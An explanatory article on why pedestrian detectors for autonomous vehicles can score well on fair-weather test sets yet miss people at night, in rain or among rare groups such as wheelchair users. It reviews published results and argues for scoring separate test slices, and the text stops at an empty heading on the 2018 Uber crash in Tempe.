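# Pedestrian detection failures in autonomous vehicles: fair-weather test data and the case for out-of-distribution test slices

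## How pedestrian detectors are trained and scored

A pedestrian detector is a model that marks each person in a camera image or other sensor data with a box and a confidence score. Cars that brake or drive by themselves use detectors to find the people around them. Researchers and developers judge a detector mainly by its score on a test set, a collection of images in which human annotators have marked the pedestrians. For several years, the field measured its progress on test sets from dry streets in daylight. A detector can do well on these and still miss people in rain, glare or darkness, or people who are rare in its training data, such as wheelchair users. An average score can hide these failures almost completely.

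A research detector is a model that researchers train and score on stored images, and no car depends on it. A driver-assistance system steers or brakes, but a human must supervise it. One example is automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. An automated driving system does all the driving in the conditions for which its developer has declared it fit, although a test car may still carry a human as a backup. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) considered a detection rate of about 90% acceptable for driver assistance if false alarms are close to zero, but wrote that a driverless car needs a much better rate. Missing a pedestrian in one stored image does not necessarily mean that a vehicle would miss that person on the road, because a vehicle films many images a second and many vehicles also carry radar or lidar (a laser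 scanner that measures distance).

### From labelled images to boxes

Annotators first draw a box around each person, car, bus and so on in thousands of street images. The detector is a neural network, a calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in an image and outputs candidate boxes, each with a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training software compares these boxes with the annotators' boxes, calculates a penalty for every object missed, misplaced or misnamed, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. It then repeats the process with the next batch of images. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors this way on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American collection of driving videos. The images contained 139,549 labelled cars and 16,784 labelled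 people, and the training went through the full set 100 times.

The penalty is a total over all the training examples, so training can bring it down to a low value without the network learning to find rare kinds of pedestrians. For example, if one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, wheelchair users contribute roughly a thousandth of the pedestrian part of the total.

### The scoring measures

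Counting a detector's hits and misses requires a rule for when a box has found a person. The usual rule uses intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box divided by the total area the two cover. Most researchers count a box as correct if this value is at least 0.5. Two boxes of equal size must share at least two thirds of their area, rather than half, to reach that threshold.

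Suppose ten people are present and the detector reports eight, of whom six match a real person. Its recall, the share of the people present that it finds, is 60%. Its miss rate is one minus recall, or 40%. Its precision, the share of its reported people who are really there, is 75%. All three depend on the confidence threshold below which the software discards a box. A lower threshold gives higher recall and usually lower precision. Average precision avoids the need to choose a threshold by combining precision over all thresholds into one number. mAP50 is average precision averaged over the object classes, with 0.5 as the overlap required for a match.

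In Mahin and colleagues' clear-daylight test, the strongest detector was YOLO11m, a current research model. Its precision for people was 75% and its recall was 55%, so it missed almost half of the labelled people, probably in large part because many of them are small in the image. Faster R-CNN, an older design, found 59% of the people, but only 35% of the people it reported were real. YOLO11m's mAP50 averaged 0.68 over cars, buses, trucks and people. It was 0.83 for cars and much lower for the other classes, including 0.64 for people, so the average alone makes pedestrian detection look better than it is, even in clear weather.

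A confidence score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a detection has a 90% chance of being right. In the same test, Faster R-CNN's scores differed from how often it was right by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with about two points for the YOLO detectors.

Specialists in pedestrian detection often prefer the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate on a logarithmic scale over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. Lower is better. The headline figure usually covers only the "Reasonable" subset, which *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) defines as people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. On Caltech, a test set from Los Angeles, the paper's main detector had a miss rate of 6.2% on the Reasonable subset and 55.3% for people who were between 20% and 65% visible. Researchers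 have long scored partly hidden and small pedestrians separately, and could do the same for different weather conditions or wheelchair users.

Scores from different benchmarks can seldom be compared directly. For example, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) dropped the overlap rule for its three-dimensional test and matched objects by the distance between their centres on the ground. It did this because a pedestrian's footprint is so small that a slight error in position leaves no overlap.

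### What a held-out test proves

Developers score a detector on images that they held out of its training. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) divides its 100,000 videos into 70,000 for training, 10,000 for tuning and 20,000 for the final test. A network that had only memorised its training images would fail such a test. A good result suggests that the detector will do about as well on more data of the same kind, from the same cameras and places and with the same mix of weather and people.

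A held-out test from the same source as the training data doesn't support claims about how a detector will perform on data of another kind. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. A case is out-of-distribution if it is absent from the training data, or too rare there for anyone to assume the model has learned it. Such cases are missing from the held-out test for the same reason they are missing from the training data.

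Where the test set does contain a few hard cases, averaging comes in. A test slice is a part of the test data that a stated condition picks out, such as night, rain or wheelchair user, and that the tester scores separately. If the slices do not overlap and together cover the whole test set, the overall recall is

$$R = \sum_s w_s \, R_s$$

where $w_s$ is the share of all test pedestrians who fall in slice $s$ and $R_s$ is the recall in that slice. An invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians shows how this works out.

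| Slice | Pedestrians | Recall | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 9,700 | 95% | 9,215 |
| Rain or darkness | 250 | 64% | 160 |
| Wheelchair users | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| All | 10,000 | 93.9% | 9,390 |

If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the pedestrians in a test set, a detector that misses 70% of them can have an overall recall of 93.9%. If it missed all of them, overall recall would fall to 93.75%, a change that most readers of a results table would attribute to noise. A change in recall on one slice changes overall recall by that amount multiplied by the slice's share of the test set, so a 30-point drop on this slice lowers overall recall by only 0.15 points.

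The same arithmetic affects what developers choose to improve. Doubling recall for wheelchair users from 30% to 60% would add 15 detected pedestrians, while raising daylight recall from 95% to 95.2% would add about 19. A team acting in good faith to raise the overall score would therefore gain more from the small daylight improvement.

The overall score also depends on how common each condition is in the test set, but the danger to pedestrians depends on how common those conditions are on the street. In a city where 30% of pedestrians are encountered in rain or darkness, and ignoring wheelchair users, the same detector would find 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 64%, or about 85.7%, of pedestrians. Its miss rate would more than double, from about 6% on the test set to about 14% in the city.

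A judgement about safety should therefore weight each condition by how often it occurs where the cars drive. The operational design domain, the roads, weather, light and speeds in which a driving system is declared fit to work, determines which conditions count. If a developer excludes heavy snow, recall in heavy snow is left out of the overall figure, provided that the system really does not drive in it. But the operational design domain only lists conditions, and someone still has to find out how often each one occurs.

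O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, tested the reweighting on a real detector. They measured the recall of a Faster R-CNN on 10,000 BDD100K images in 60 slices, which combined ten levels of image brightness, three types of street scene and whether the person was in the road. They used these slice recalls to predict the overall recall on 70,000 other BDD100K images, sorted by day or night and by small or large groups of people. The observed recall ranged from 47% to 87%, too widely for a single average to predict, and most of the predictions were within five percentage points of it.

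Applying the slice recalls to two other datasets, JAAD and Cityscapes, raised the error to around ten points. The estimates were too pessimistic for JAAD and too optimistic for Cityscapes. Reweighting assumes that recall within each slice stays the same and that only the slices' shares of the data change. A new camera, or a new way of mounting it, can break that assumption.

Choosing the slices is also difficult. A wheelchair user crossing at night belongs to two slices, but the sum works only if each person is counted once, so the tester has to create a separate slice for wheelchair users at night. Each added condition multiplies the number of slices, and soon some have no people in them. O'Brien and colleagues cautiously counted an untested slice as a complete failure, and they used only three conditions, partly to limit the number of empty slices. Even so, their test images showed 11,169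 people outside the road and only 484 in it, where a car is most likely to hit them. The 50 wheelchair users in the invented example would also be a small sample for calculating a percentage.

### Light and weather in the main datasets

How far the complaint about fair-weather data is justified depends on the dataset.

| Dataset | Filmed in | Night | Wet weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Los Angeles | none | none |
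| KITTI | Karlsruhe and surroundings | none | none |
| CityPersons | 27 cities, mostly German | none | none or little |
| EuroCity Persons | 31 cities in 12 European countries | 15% of images | included |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 11.6% of frames | rain in 19.4% of frames |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area and other US regions | about half of videos | rain, snow and fog included |

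Braun and colleagues, who compiled their comparison to show what their own EuroCity Persons added, list the three oldest datasets as entirely daylight and dry, and write that this hampers their use for real-world applications. According to *CityPersons* (2017), its training images come from three seasons and "various weather conditions", but O'Brien and colleagues describe Cityscapes, the source of those images, as fair-weather daytime material. Grey skies and wet roads may account for the difference.

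In nuScenes, 88.4% of the annotated frames were recorded in daytime. Between 69% and 81% must be both dry and in daylight, depending on how many of the rainy frames were also recorded at night. These shares don't reflect how often it rains in Boston or Singapore, because Caesar and colleagues picked the 1,000 scenes by hand for interest and variety.

Yu and colleagues report that BDD100K has about as many night videos as day videos, and six weather labels. Mahin and colleagues took 17,744 clear daytime images from it for training, tuning and testing, about 18% of its 100,000 images. The "clear" label excludes overcast and partly cloudy scenes, which have their own labels. Mahin and colleagues describe the large driving datasets as dominated by clear daytime scenes, which is true of the older ones but not of BDD100K.

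Even when a dataset includes night images, published scores may leave them out. EuroCity Persons has more than 7,000, but Hasan and colleagues used only the daytime images so that their results would be comparable with earlier papers. Once a field starts comparing daytime scores, later researchers have a reason to do the same.

### Three causes of a miss

How to fix a detector that does badly on a slice depends on the cause. The scenes may look different from those in training, the kind of person in the slice may be rare or absent in the training data, or the labels or specification may omit the category.

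Weather and light change how people look, which can cause a detector to miss them. Yu and colleagues tested how much of this problem training data can fix. A detector trained on 30,000 daytime images reached an average precision of 30.6 by day and 23.6 at other times (night, dawn and dusk). Training on 30,000 images from those other times raised the second score to 25.3, and training on a random mixture of the same size raised it to 26.0. Training on images from the test conditions thus recovered about two of the seven points. The rest of the gap remained, presumably because dark images hold less information, and a different sensor may reduce it more than further images from the same camera would. The scores cover all ten object classes in the dataset, so the results for pedestrians alone may differ.

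A detector can miss a person even in perfect light if people like them are rare in its training data. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, examined more than 90,000 labelled people in six driving datasets and found that children, wheelchair users and users of small personal vehicles were extremely under-represented. Collecting more examples is worthwhile for these groups, since even a dataset with many night and rain scenes can lack them.

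A missing category is hard to notice. If a group of road users appears neither in the labels nor in the specification, the developer's written account of what the system must recognise and how it must respond, training does not reward the network for detecting them and the test does not penalise it for missing them. Benchmarks leave out some categories by design. The nuScenes dataset has 23 annotated classes, but its detection task scores only ten, so anything outside those ten does not affect the result. Adding more images of the same sort will not help, and no test slice can reveal the failure until somebody adds the label.

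In practice, the causes of failure overlap. A wheelchair user in the dark is both unusual and badly lit, and a detector that finds the person but labels them "rider" when the test set says "pedestrian" gets no credit for the detection.

### Testing on another dataset

The simplest way to measure what a held-out test does not is to train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. Hasan and colleagues did this in 2020 with pedestrian-specific detectors, which led the benchmarks at the time, and with general object detectors. The table gives log-average miss rates in per cent on the Reasonable subset for five of these detectors, of which the first three are pedestrian-specific and the last two are general.

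| Detector | Trained on Caltech, tested on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons, tested on CityPersons | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| CSP | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| ALFNet | 6.1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 47.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |

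The pedestrian-specific detectors' miss rates on Caltech more than doubled when they were trained on CityPersons images instead of Caltech images. When trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, every detector did far worse, and the best of them missed over a third of the pedestrians. Both datasets show daylight, so darkness did not cause these failures. The datasets differ in their cities, their cameras (Caltech images are 640 by 480 pixels, CityPersons images 2,048 by 1,024), and the variety of people they show (fewer than 1,300 individuals in Caltech, more than 19,000 in CityPersons).

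Hasan and colleagues blamed both the narrow training data and the design of the specialised detectors. Many detectors start from preset box shapes, and specialists had adjusted these and other details to suit the pedestrians in familiar benchmarks. One comparison isolates the effect of such adjustments on an early version of Faster R-CNN trained on CityPersons. They lowered its miss rate on CityPersons from 24.1% to 15.4% but raised it on Caltech from 17.6% to 21.1%. These results suggest that the adjustments had fitted the detector to one dataset, but another result weakens that evidence. When trained on Caltech, the adjusted version also did better on a dataset it had not been trained on, with a miss rate of 46.9% against 52.4%. The general detectors' lead was not uniform, as the specialised detector BGCNet beat Faster R-CNN on Caltech after training on CityPersons.

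The finding about training data is firmer. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on Wider Pedestrian, a collection of street and surveillance images, and then on EuroCity Persons. Its miss rate on Caltech fell to 2.5%, below that of every detector in the table that had been trained on Caltech itself, so varied data from other sources helped more than data from the benchmark. The same detector's miss rate for people who were largely hidden was still 31.0%.

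Later work has found the same weakness in newer models. A follow-up study, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), repeated the comparison and again found that general detectors usually transfer better to other datasets. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), a YOLOv7 pedestrian detector trained only on KITTI reached 11.1% mAP on BDD100K, while one trained on BDD100K reached about 67% there and 64.1% on KITTI. As with Caltech and CityPersons, detectors lost much more accuracy going from the narrower dataset to the broader one than in the other direction. A large dataset can still be too narrow to train a detector that transfers well. Among the infrared datasets compared in *Descriptor* (2026), LLVIP is far larger than most of the others, but detectors trained on it did poorly on other datasets.

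A cross-dataset test changes the camera, the country, the weather and the labelling rules all at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the drop in score. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the labels. They trained one Faster R-CNN on each of four datasets, tested each on all four, and then scored the results again with every predicted category replaced by the nearest category name in the target dataset. In their table of all the pairs, this raised scores by 0.012 to 0.036, while detectors tested on their own dataset scored between 0.20 and 0.40. Another table lists gains of up to 0.25 for single pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They concluded that mismatched labels explain part of the loss and that, in the worst cases, differences in how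 the images look explain most of it.

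## A detector trained in clear daylight and tested in fog, rain, snow and darkness

A test on a second dataset is easier to interpret if the tester sorts the images by weather. Mahin and colleagues did this with ACDC (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a dataset of Swiss street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They used it to test the five detectors they had trained on clear daytime images from BDD100K, without retraining them.

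Three of the detectors, the small YOLOv8n and the medium-sized YOLOv8m and YOLO11m, are versions of YOLO, which predicts all its boxes in one pass over the image. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, proposing regions that may contain an object and then classifying each one. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of an image to every other part. Researchers often try to prepare detectors for bad weather by adding artificial fog or rain to the training images. Mahin and colleagues left out such methods because they wanted to know how an ordinary detector performs in weather absent from its training data.

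They measured the loss in each condition as a percentage of the detector's score in clear daylight:

$$\text{Drop} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{mAP50}_{\text{clear}} - \text{mAP50}_{\text{weather}}}{\text{mAP50}_{\text{clear}}} \times 100\right)$$

The formula also works for a single class of object. YOLO11m's score for people was 34.6% lower at night (0.418) than in clear daylight (0.639). The table shows how much the score for people dropped for each of the five detectors.

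| Detector | Clear score for people | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.53 | 13.0% | 27.1% | 9.0% | 41.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.63 | 10.4% | 24.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% |
| YOLO11m | 0.64 | 10.2% | 23.6% | 10.0% | 34.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.49 | 9.3% | 20.7% | 3.5% | 36.9% |
| DETR | 0.19 | 11.4% | 27.3% | 1.1% | 49.1% |

Every detector did worst at night and next worst in rain. YOLO11m's score fell mainly because it missed more people, and false alarms contributed little. Its precision for people stayed between 72% and 81% in every condition, while its miss rate rose from 45% in clear daylight to 53% in snow, 55% in fog, 58% in rain and 64% at night. In the night images, it found about 300 of the 829 people and raised about 100 false alarms. YOLOv8n, the smallest of the five detectors, missed three quarters of the people at night.

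### Averages over four kinds of object

Mahin and colleagues' main figures are mAP50 averages over four classes, weighted equally regardless of how many examples of each class are in the test set. YOLO11m's average did not fall in fog, and the reason can be seen in the scores for each class.

| Class | Clear score | Fog score | Objects in fog | Night score | Objects at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
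| Cars | 0.831 | 0.826 | 2,134 | 0.652 | 2,000 |
| Buses | 0.623 | 0.693 | 23 | 0.139 | 57 |
| Trucks | 0.634 | 0.659 | 401 | 0.057 | 22 |
| People | 0.639 | 0.573 | 238 | 0.418 | 829 |
| Average | 0.682 | 0.688 | | 0.317 | |

In fog, YOLO11m's score fell by 0.065 on 238 people, but a gain of 0.070 on 23 buses offset that loss, and a small gain on trucks raised the average slightly above its clear-weather level. The Drop formula records any gain in the average as zero, so the published figure is 0.00%. Without the buses, the average would have fallen by 2.2%. However, 23 buses are too few for much confidence in their score, and with only 238 people in fog, chance may also explain part of the fall in the score for people.

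The same averaging exaggerates the drop in the score for people at night. YOLO11m's average fell by 53.6%, but its score for people fell by 34.6% and its score for cars by 21.6%. Most of the fall in the average came from buses and trucks. The night images contain only 22 trucks, and each of the three YOLO detectors found five of them. The largest figure in Mahin and colleagues' abstract, a fall of 62.9% for DETR at night, is the same kind of average. They conclude that buses are the class most sensitive to weather. The rain results support this better than the night results, because the rain test had 200 buses and YOLO11m's score for them fell by half.

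### A ratio to each detector's own baseline

To compare the detectors over all four conditions, Mahin and colleagues defined a Weather Robustness Index:

$$\text{WRI} = \frac{\text{average mAP50 over the four ACDC conditions}}{\text{mAP50 in clear weather}}$$

Faster R-CNN came first for robustness with a score of 0.80, which was rated "moderately robust", while YOLO11m's 0.75 was rated "moderately weak". But YOLO11m scored higher in each of the four bad-weather conditions, averaging 0.51 against Faster R-CNN's 0.45. Faster R-CNN came first because its clear-weather score was lower, at 0.56 against YOLO11m's 0.68, so its bad-weather average was a larger fraction of its clear-weather score.

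In snow, DETR's score for people fell by only 1.1%, the smallest fall in the table, but it was already low at 0.187 and fell to 0.185, while YOLO11m still scored 0.575 on the same images. Much of the difference between detectors on the index also comes from buses and trucks. For people alone, the index is 0.82 for Faster R-CNN and 0.80 for YOLO11m.

Either detector could be safer for pedestrians, despite YOLO11m's higher score. Faster R-CNN found more of the people in every condition (53% against YOLO11m's 45% in fog, 48% against 42% in rain, 56% against 47% in snow and 39% against 36% at night), but it did so by reporting far more boxes. In the 487 night images, it found about 23 more people than YOLO11m and raised about 600 more false alarms. A car that braked for every false alarm would be unusable, but ignoring doubtful boxes would lose the extra detections. The comparison also depends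 on the confidence thresholds, which Mahin and colleagues do not give.

### Confidence scores and missed people

A car's software has to decide which boxes to act on, so it matters whether the confidence scores remain trustworthy in bad weather. Mahin and colleagues checked this with the expected calibration error. They sorted each detector's boxes into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of its boxes that were correct:

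$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of boxes in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of boxes the detector reported. YOLO11m's error fell from 2.1 percentage points in clear daylight to 1.4 at night. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 20 points to 26 at night and 28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 44 to 58 at night.

Mahin and colleagues take the YOLO detectors' low calibration error as a sign that their confidence is reliable in bad weather, which is correct for the boxes these detectors report. The calculation leaves out any person for whom the detector reports no box, so YOLO11m's calibration error could improve at night while its miss rate for people rose from 45% to 64%. The error also covers all four classes together, and more than two thirds of the labelled objects at night are cars.

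Good calibration is still useful, as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) show in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. Suppose a developer will accept $\lambda$ false alarms to avoid one missed object. Keeping a box that has a probability $p$ of being real costs $1 - p$ false alarms on average, and discarding it costs $\lambda p$. The cheapest rule is therefore to keep the box whenever

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

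If one miss counts as much as 10 false alarms ($\lambda = 10$), the software should keep every box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real. Based on the two detectors' results for people at night, a developer would prefer Faster R-CNN only if one miss counted as much as more than about 26 false alarms.

The rule works only if the probabilities are right. Taylor and colleagues estimated them from a detector's output on 21,831 BDD100K images and checked them on DAWN, about 1,000 real photographs of traffic in bad weather. In DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes with estimated probabilities near the 9.1% cutoff were real, so the rule discarded some boxes that correct probabilities would have kept.

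Taylor and colleagues also measured what it costs to bring misses back down by lowering the threshold. They used YOLOv8x, a large detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and left the network unchanged. For each condition, they looked for the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfied

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of images used to set the threshold, $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed per image, and $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the developer will tolerate. The terms with $n+1$ make the threshold slightly more cautious when there are few images. On average, the method then keeps misses within the limit on new images of the same kind.

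When the confidence threshold was set to keep misses within 20% on clear BDD100K days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, counting vehicles and cyclists as well as pedestrians. Lowering the threshold for the night images brought misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box even at a confidence of 0.001, so no threshold could have recovered them.

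Taylor and colleagues review two earlier studies with similar results. Oksuz and colleagues (2023) set a Faster R-CNN's thresholds on one driving dataset and tested it on images from BDD100K. The detector missed 58% of the objects, while only 13% of its reported boxes were wrong. Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) recalibrated a detector's confidence scores and nearly halved its calibration error in artificial fog, but the fog still made its boxes less accurate.

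### Weather or a change of dataset

Like any cross-dataset test, the one by Mahin and colleagues changes the country, the camera and the labelling rules as well as the weather and light. It therefore doesn't isolate the loss "caused solely by environmental domain shift", meaning the change in weather and light, although they write that it does. Sakaridis and colleagues filmed ACDC in Switzerland with a GoPro camera, mounted in front of the windscreen at night and behind it in fog, rain and snow. They kept only the parts of each recording where the weather was intense, then picked images by hand for complexity and variety.

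ACDC's annotators first marked what they could recognise in the bad-weather image. They then used the surrounding video and a picture of the same place in clear daylight to label parts that nobody could make out from the image alone. A detector tested on ACDC may therefore be marked as missing some people whom a human looking at the same image would also have missed. Tests on an ordinary night dataset may instead leave some missed people uncounted, since annotators will not label a person they cannot see in a dark image. ACDC's 2021 labels also give a category to each pixel, while BDD100K's labels are boxes, and the two sets of annotators may have followed different rules about where one person ends and the next begins.

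The scenes also seem to differ. Mahin and colleagues' clear test images contain about 1.2 people each and the foggy ones about 0.5, while the foggy images contain more trucks. The rain set has 1,661 images, but Sakaridis and colleagues list only 1,000 rainy images, of which 500 have public labels. Mahin and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the rain results deserve more caution than the others.

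The results for cars suggest that the change of dataset did not do much damage by itself. YOLO11m scored 0.831 for cars in clear BDD100K images, 0.826 in ACDC's fog and 0.835 in its snow. If Swiss streets or the GoPro camera had made detection much harder, the scores for cars should have fallen too. The change may have affected the results for people more, because people are smaller and harder to detect. Comparing ACDC's own conditions avoids part of this problem. YOLO11m found 47% of the people in the snow images and 36% in the night images, which were taken in the same country with the same model of camera.

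Sakaridis and colleagues also recorded images that could serve as a better control. For every bad-weather recording, they drove the same route again in clear daylight and matched the two recordings by GPS position. Testing the five detectors on these clear Swiss images would show how much their scores fall because of the change of dataset alone. Mahin and colleagues do not report such a test. The people in the clear images would first need to be labelled, since the 2021 annotators labelled only the bad-weather ones.

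### Artificial weather on the same images

Another way to hold the country, camera and labels constant is to alter the test images with software. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, subtitled "Autonomous Driving when Winter is Coming", applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to three standard test sets. The corruptions include snow, frost and fog, but also blur, noise and digital artefacts. The benchmark score averages a detector's performance $P$ over all of them:

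$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

Michaelis and colleagues also divided this score by the score on the clean images, which gives a ratio like Mahin and colleagues' index. They ranked detectors by the absolute score rather than the ratio, so a detector could not rank higher just because it did poorly on clean images.

On Cityscapes, the German street dataset, a Faster R-CNN scored 36.4 on clean images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, a loss of two thirds. Blur and noise contributed to that loss, so it does not measure the effect of weather alone. A more relevant test used Foggy Cityscapes, in which software adds realistic fog of three densities to the same images. The detector's score fell from 36.4 to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog thickened. Only the fog had changed, so it must have caused the fall. A figure for "fog" means little without a density.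 The loss for all classes together ranged from 17% to 49% in this test, while Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost between nothing and 3% on average in ACDC's real fog.

It is less clear whether results on artificial weather carry over to real weather. Michaelis and colleagues trained a second detector on the ordinary images plus copies repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which discourages the detector from relying on surface texture. This raised the score in the thickest artificial fog from 18.7 to 26.2. The same method raised a day-trained detector's score on real night images from BDD100K by only one point, from 21.5 to 22.5.

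More recent results with artificial weather differ even more from those on real images. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) increased each artificial effect in steps of 2.5% until the detector's output changed, and averaged the intensity at that first failure over 100 images. Their four detectors withstood darkening up to average intensities of 88.5% to 98.8%, while two YOLO models failed in artificial snow at 15% to 19%. They concluded that the detectors could work effectively at night, but in Mahin and colleagues' real images, night was by far the worst condition and snow was one of the mildest.

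The most likely explanation is that darkening a daytime photograph lowers its brightness but keeps most of its detail, while a real night image has noise, motion blur and glare from headlights. Pettersen and Zhu warn that their rain and snow effects do not build up gradually as real weather does. Their test also counts a failure only when a detector's output differs from its output on the clear image, so a pedestrian it missed in the clear image does not count against it. Faster R-CNN was the most robust detector in this test and on Mahin and colleagues' index, but both measures compare each detector with itself.

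Images generated from scratch have a similar problem. In *t-RAIN*, Marathe and Prabhu (2023) tested a Faster R-CNN on pedestrians in DAWN's real photographs and in pictures that DALL-E 2, an image generator, had made from descriptions of bad weather. On the real photographs, the detector scored highest in snow (83) and lowest in dust (60). On the generated pictures, it scored lowest in snow (22), compared with 62 in fog and 61 in dust. A developer relying on the generated pictures would have made snow the priority for improvement, even though the detector did best in snow on real photographs.

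### Weather slices within one dataset

Scoring each weather condition separately within a single dataset keeps the weather real and the labelling rules the same. Michaelis and colleagues also did this with BDD100K. They trained a Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images and tested it on 725 images of each condition. Averaged over all object classes, it scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Another detector, trained on daytime images, scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

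Rain made almost no difference in this test, but it lowered the average scores of Mahin and colleagues' detectors by between 19% and 35%. Michaelis and colleagues point out that many BDD100K images labeled "rainy" show only a wet road. ACDC includes only images of intense rain. Results on a "rain" test slice can therefore be reassuring or alarming depending on how heavy the rain is, so a specification that requires a certain recall in rain would need to state the intensity.

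Michaelis and colleagues made their weather slices equal in size because larger test sets tend to give lower average precision. Mahin and colleagues' clear test set is about seven times as large as their fog, snow or night set. If the same effect applies here, it lowered the clear score and made the losses in fog, snow and darkness look smaller than they were.

Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) give separate scores for pedestrians in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*. They split three driving datasets (nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and A*3D) into day and night scenes, and also separated out the rainy scenes in nuScenes. They trained and tested three detectors on each dataset: YOLOv3, which uses camera images; PointPillars, which uses lidar; and AVOD, which uses both. The table gives average precision for pedestrians.

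| Test slice | Camera | Lidar | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, day | 57.8 | 44.9 | 37.2 |
| nuScenes, rain | 51.2 | 45.3 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes, night | 33.3 | 47.0 | 40.3 |
| Waymo, day | 28.9 | 47.8 | 42.0 |
| Waymo, night | 17.0 | 47.0 | 43.1 |
| A*3D, day | 55.5 | 48.8 | 38.5 |
| A*3D, night | 19.5 | 50.1 | 39.3 |

The camera detector's score for pedestrians fell at night by 42% in nuScenes, 41% in the Waymo data and 65% in A*3D. These losses are at least as large as most of those that Mahin and colleagues measured, although neither the country nor the labelling rules changed. The drop at night therefore does not depend on the switch from BDD100K to ACDC. Nor does it depend on training by day alone, since about a tenth of the nuScenes training images and a quarter of those from A*3D showed night scenes. Yu and colleagues likewise found that training on images from night,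 dawn and dusk recovered only a small part of the loss.

In rain, the camera detector's score for pedestrians fell by 11%, about half the drop that Mahin and colleagues found. Heavier rain in ACDC, the lack of rain in their training images and the change of dataset could each explain the difference, but these results don't show which of them did.

Slices within one dataset still differ in more than the weather, because the night images may not show the same streets or the same number of people as the daytime ones. Taylor and colleagues recently used the same design on BDD100K, where a clear-day setting failed to meet their thresholds at night, and their work shares this weakness. Some conditions also lack usable data. Wang, Yao and Shi collected 800 real images with glare or blur for *Edge-Assisted Object Perception for Autonomous Vehicles under Challenging Exposure and Blur Conditions*,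 but labelled only cars and trucks, so their test does not measure pedestrian detection.

### Lidar, radar and thermal cameras

Lidar supplies its own light, and darkness did almost no harm to the lidar detector that Mirza and colleagues tested. Its score for pedestrians was about two points higher at night than by day in nuScenes, about one point higher in A*3D and about one point lower in the Waymo data. The researchers suggest that lidar may benefit from the dark, because sunlight adds noise to its measurements. In nuScenes, rain did not lower the detector's score for pedestrians, but it lowered the score for cars by five points.

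The datasets of Mirza and colleagues contain no fog or snow, which are harder for lidar because droplets and flakes reflect the laser light. They cite measurements by other researchers in which lidar detected only half as much once fog or rain severely reduced visibility, and other tests in which snowflakes caused false echoes, mostly within ten metres of the sensor.

AVOD combines a camera with lidar, but the camera would not give a car a backup if the lidar failed. AVOD scored lower for pedestrians than the lidar detector in every slice. When Mirza and colleagues removed the camera images, AVOD still scored about 42 for pedestrians in A*3D, both by day and at night. When they removed the lidar data instead, it detected nothing, even in daylight. They suggest that AVOD uses lidar to propose where objects might be, so without lidar the camera images have nothing to refine. The result applies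 to one design from before 2021, and other ways of combining sensors can keep working when one of them fails.

Radar and thermal cameras should help in other conditions. Radio waves pass through fog and rain much more easily than light, but radar gives a coarse picture in which a pedestrian can be hard to tell from other objects. A thermal camera records the heat that people give off and needs no light. Bijelic and colleagues (2020), whose work Pettersen and Zhu cite, reported that a detector combining several types of sensor could maintain its performance in bad weather absent from its training data. However, the results for the LLVIP dataset showed that thermal detectors remain sensitive to their training data.

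## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

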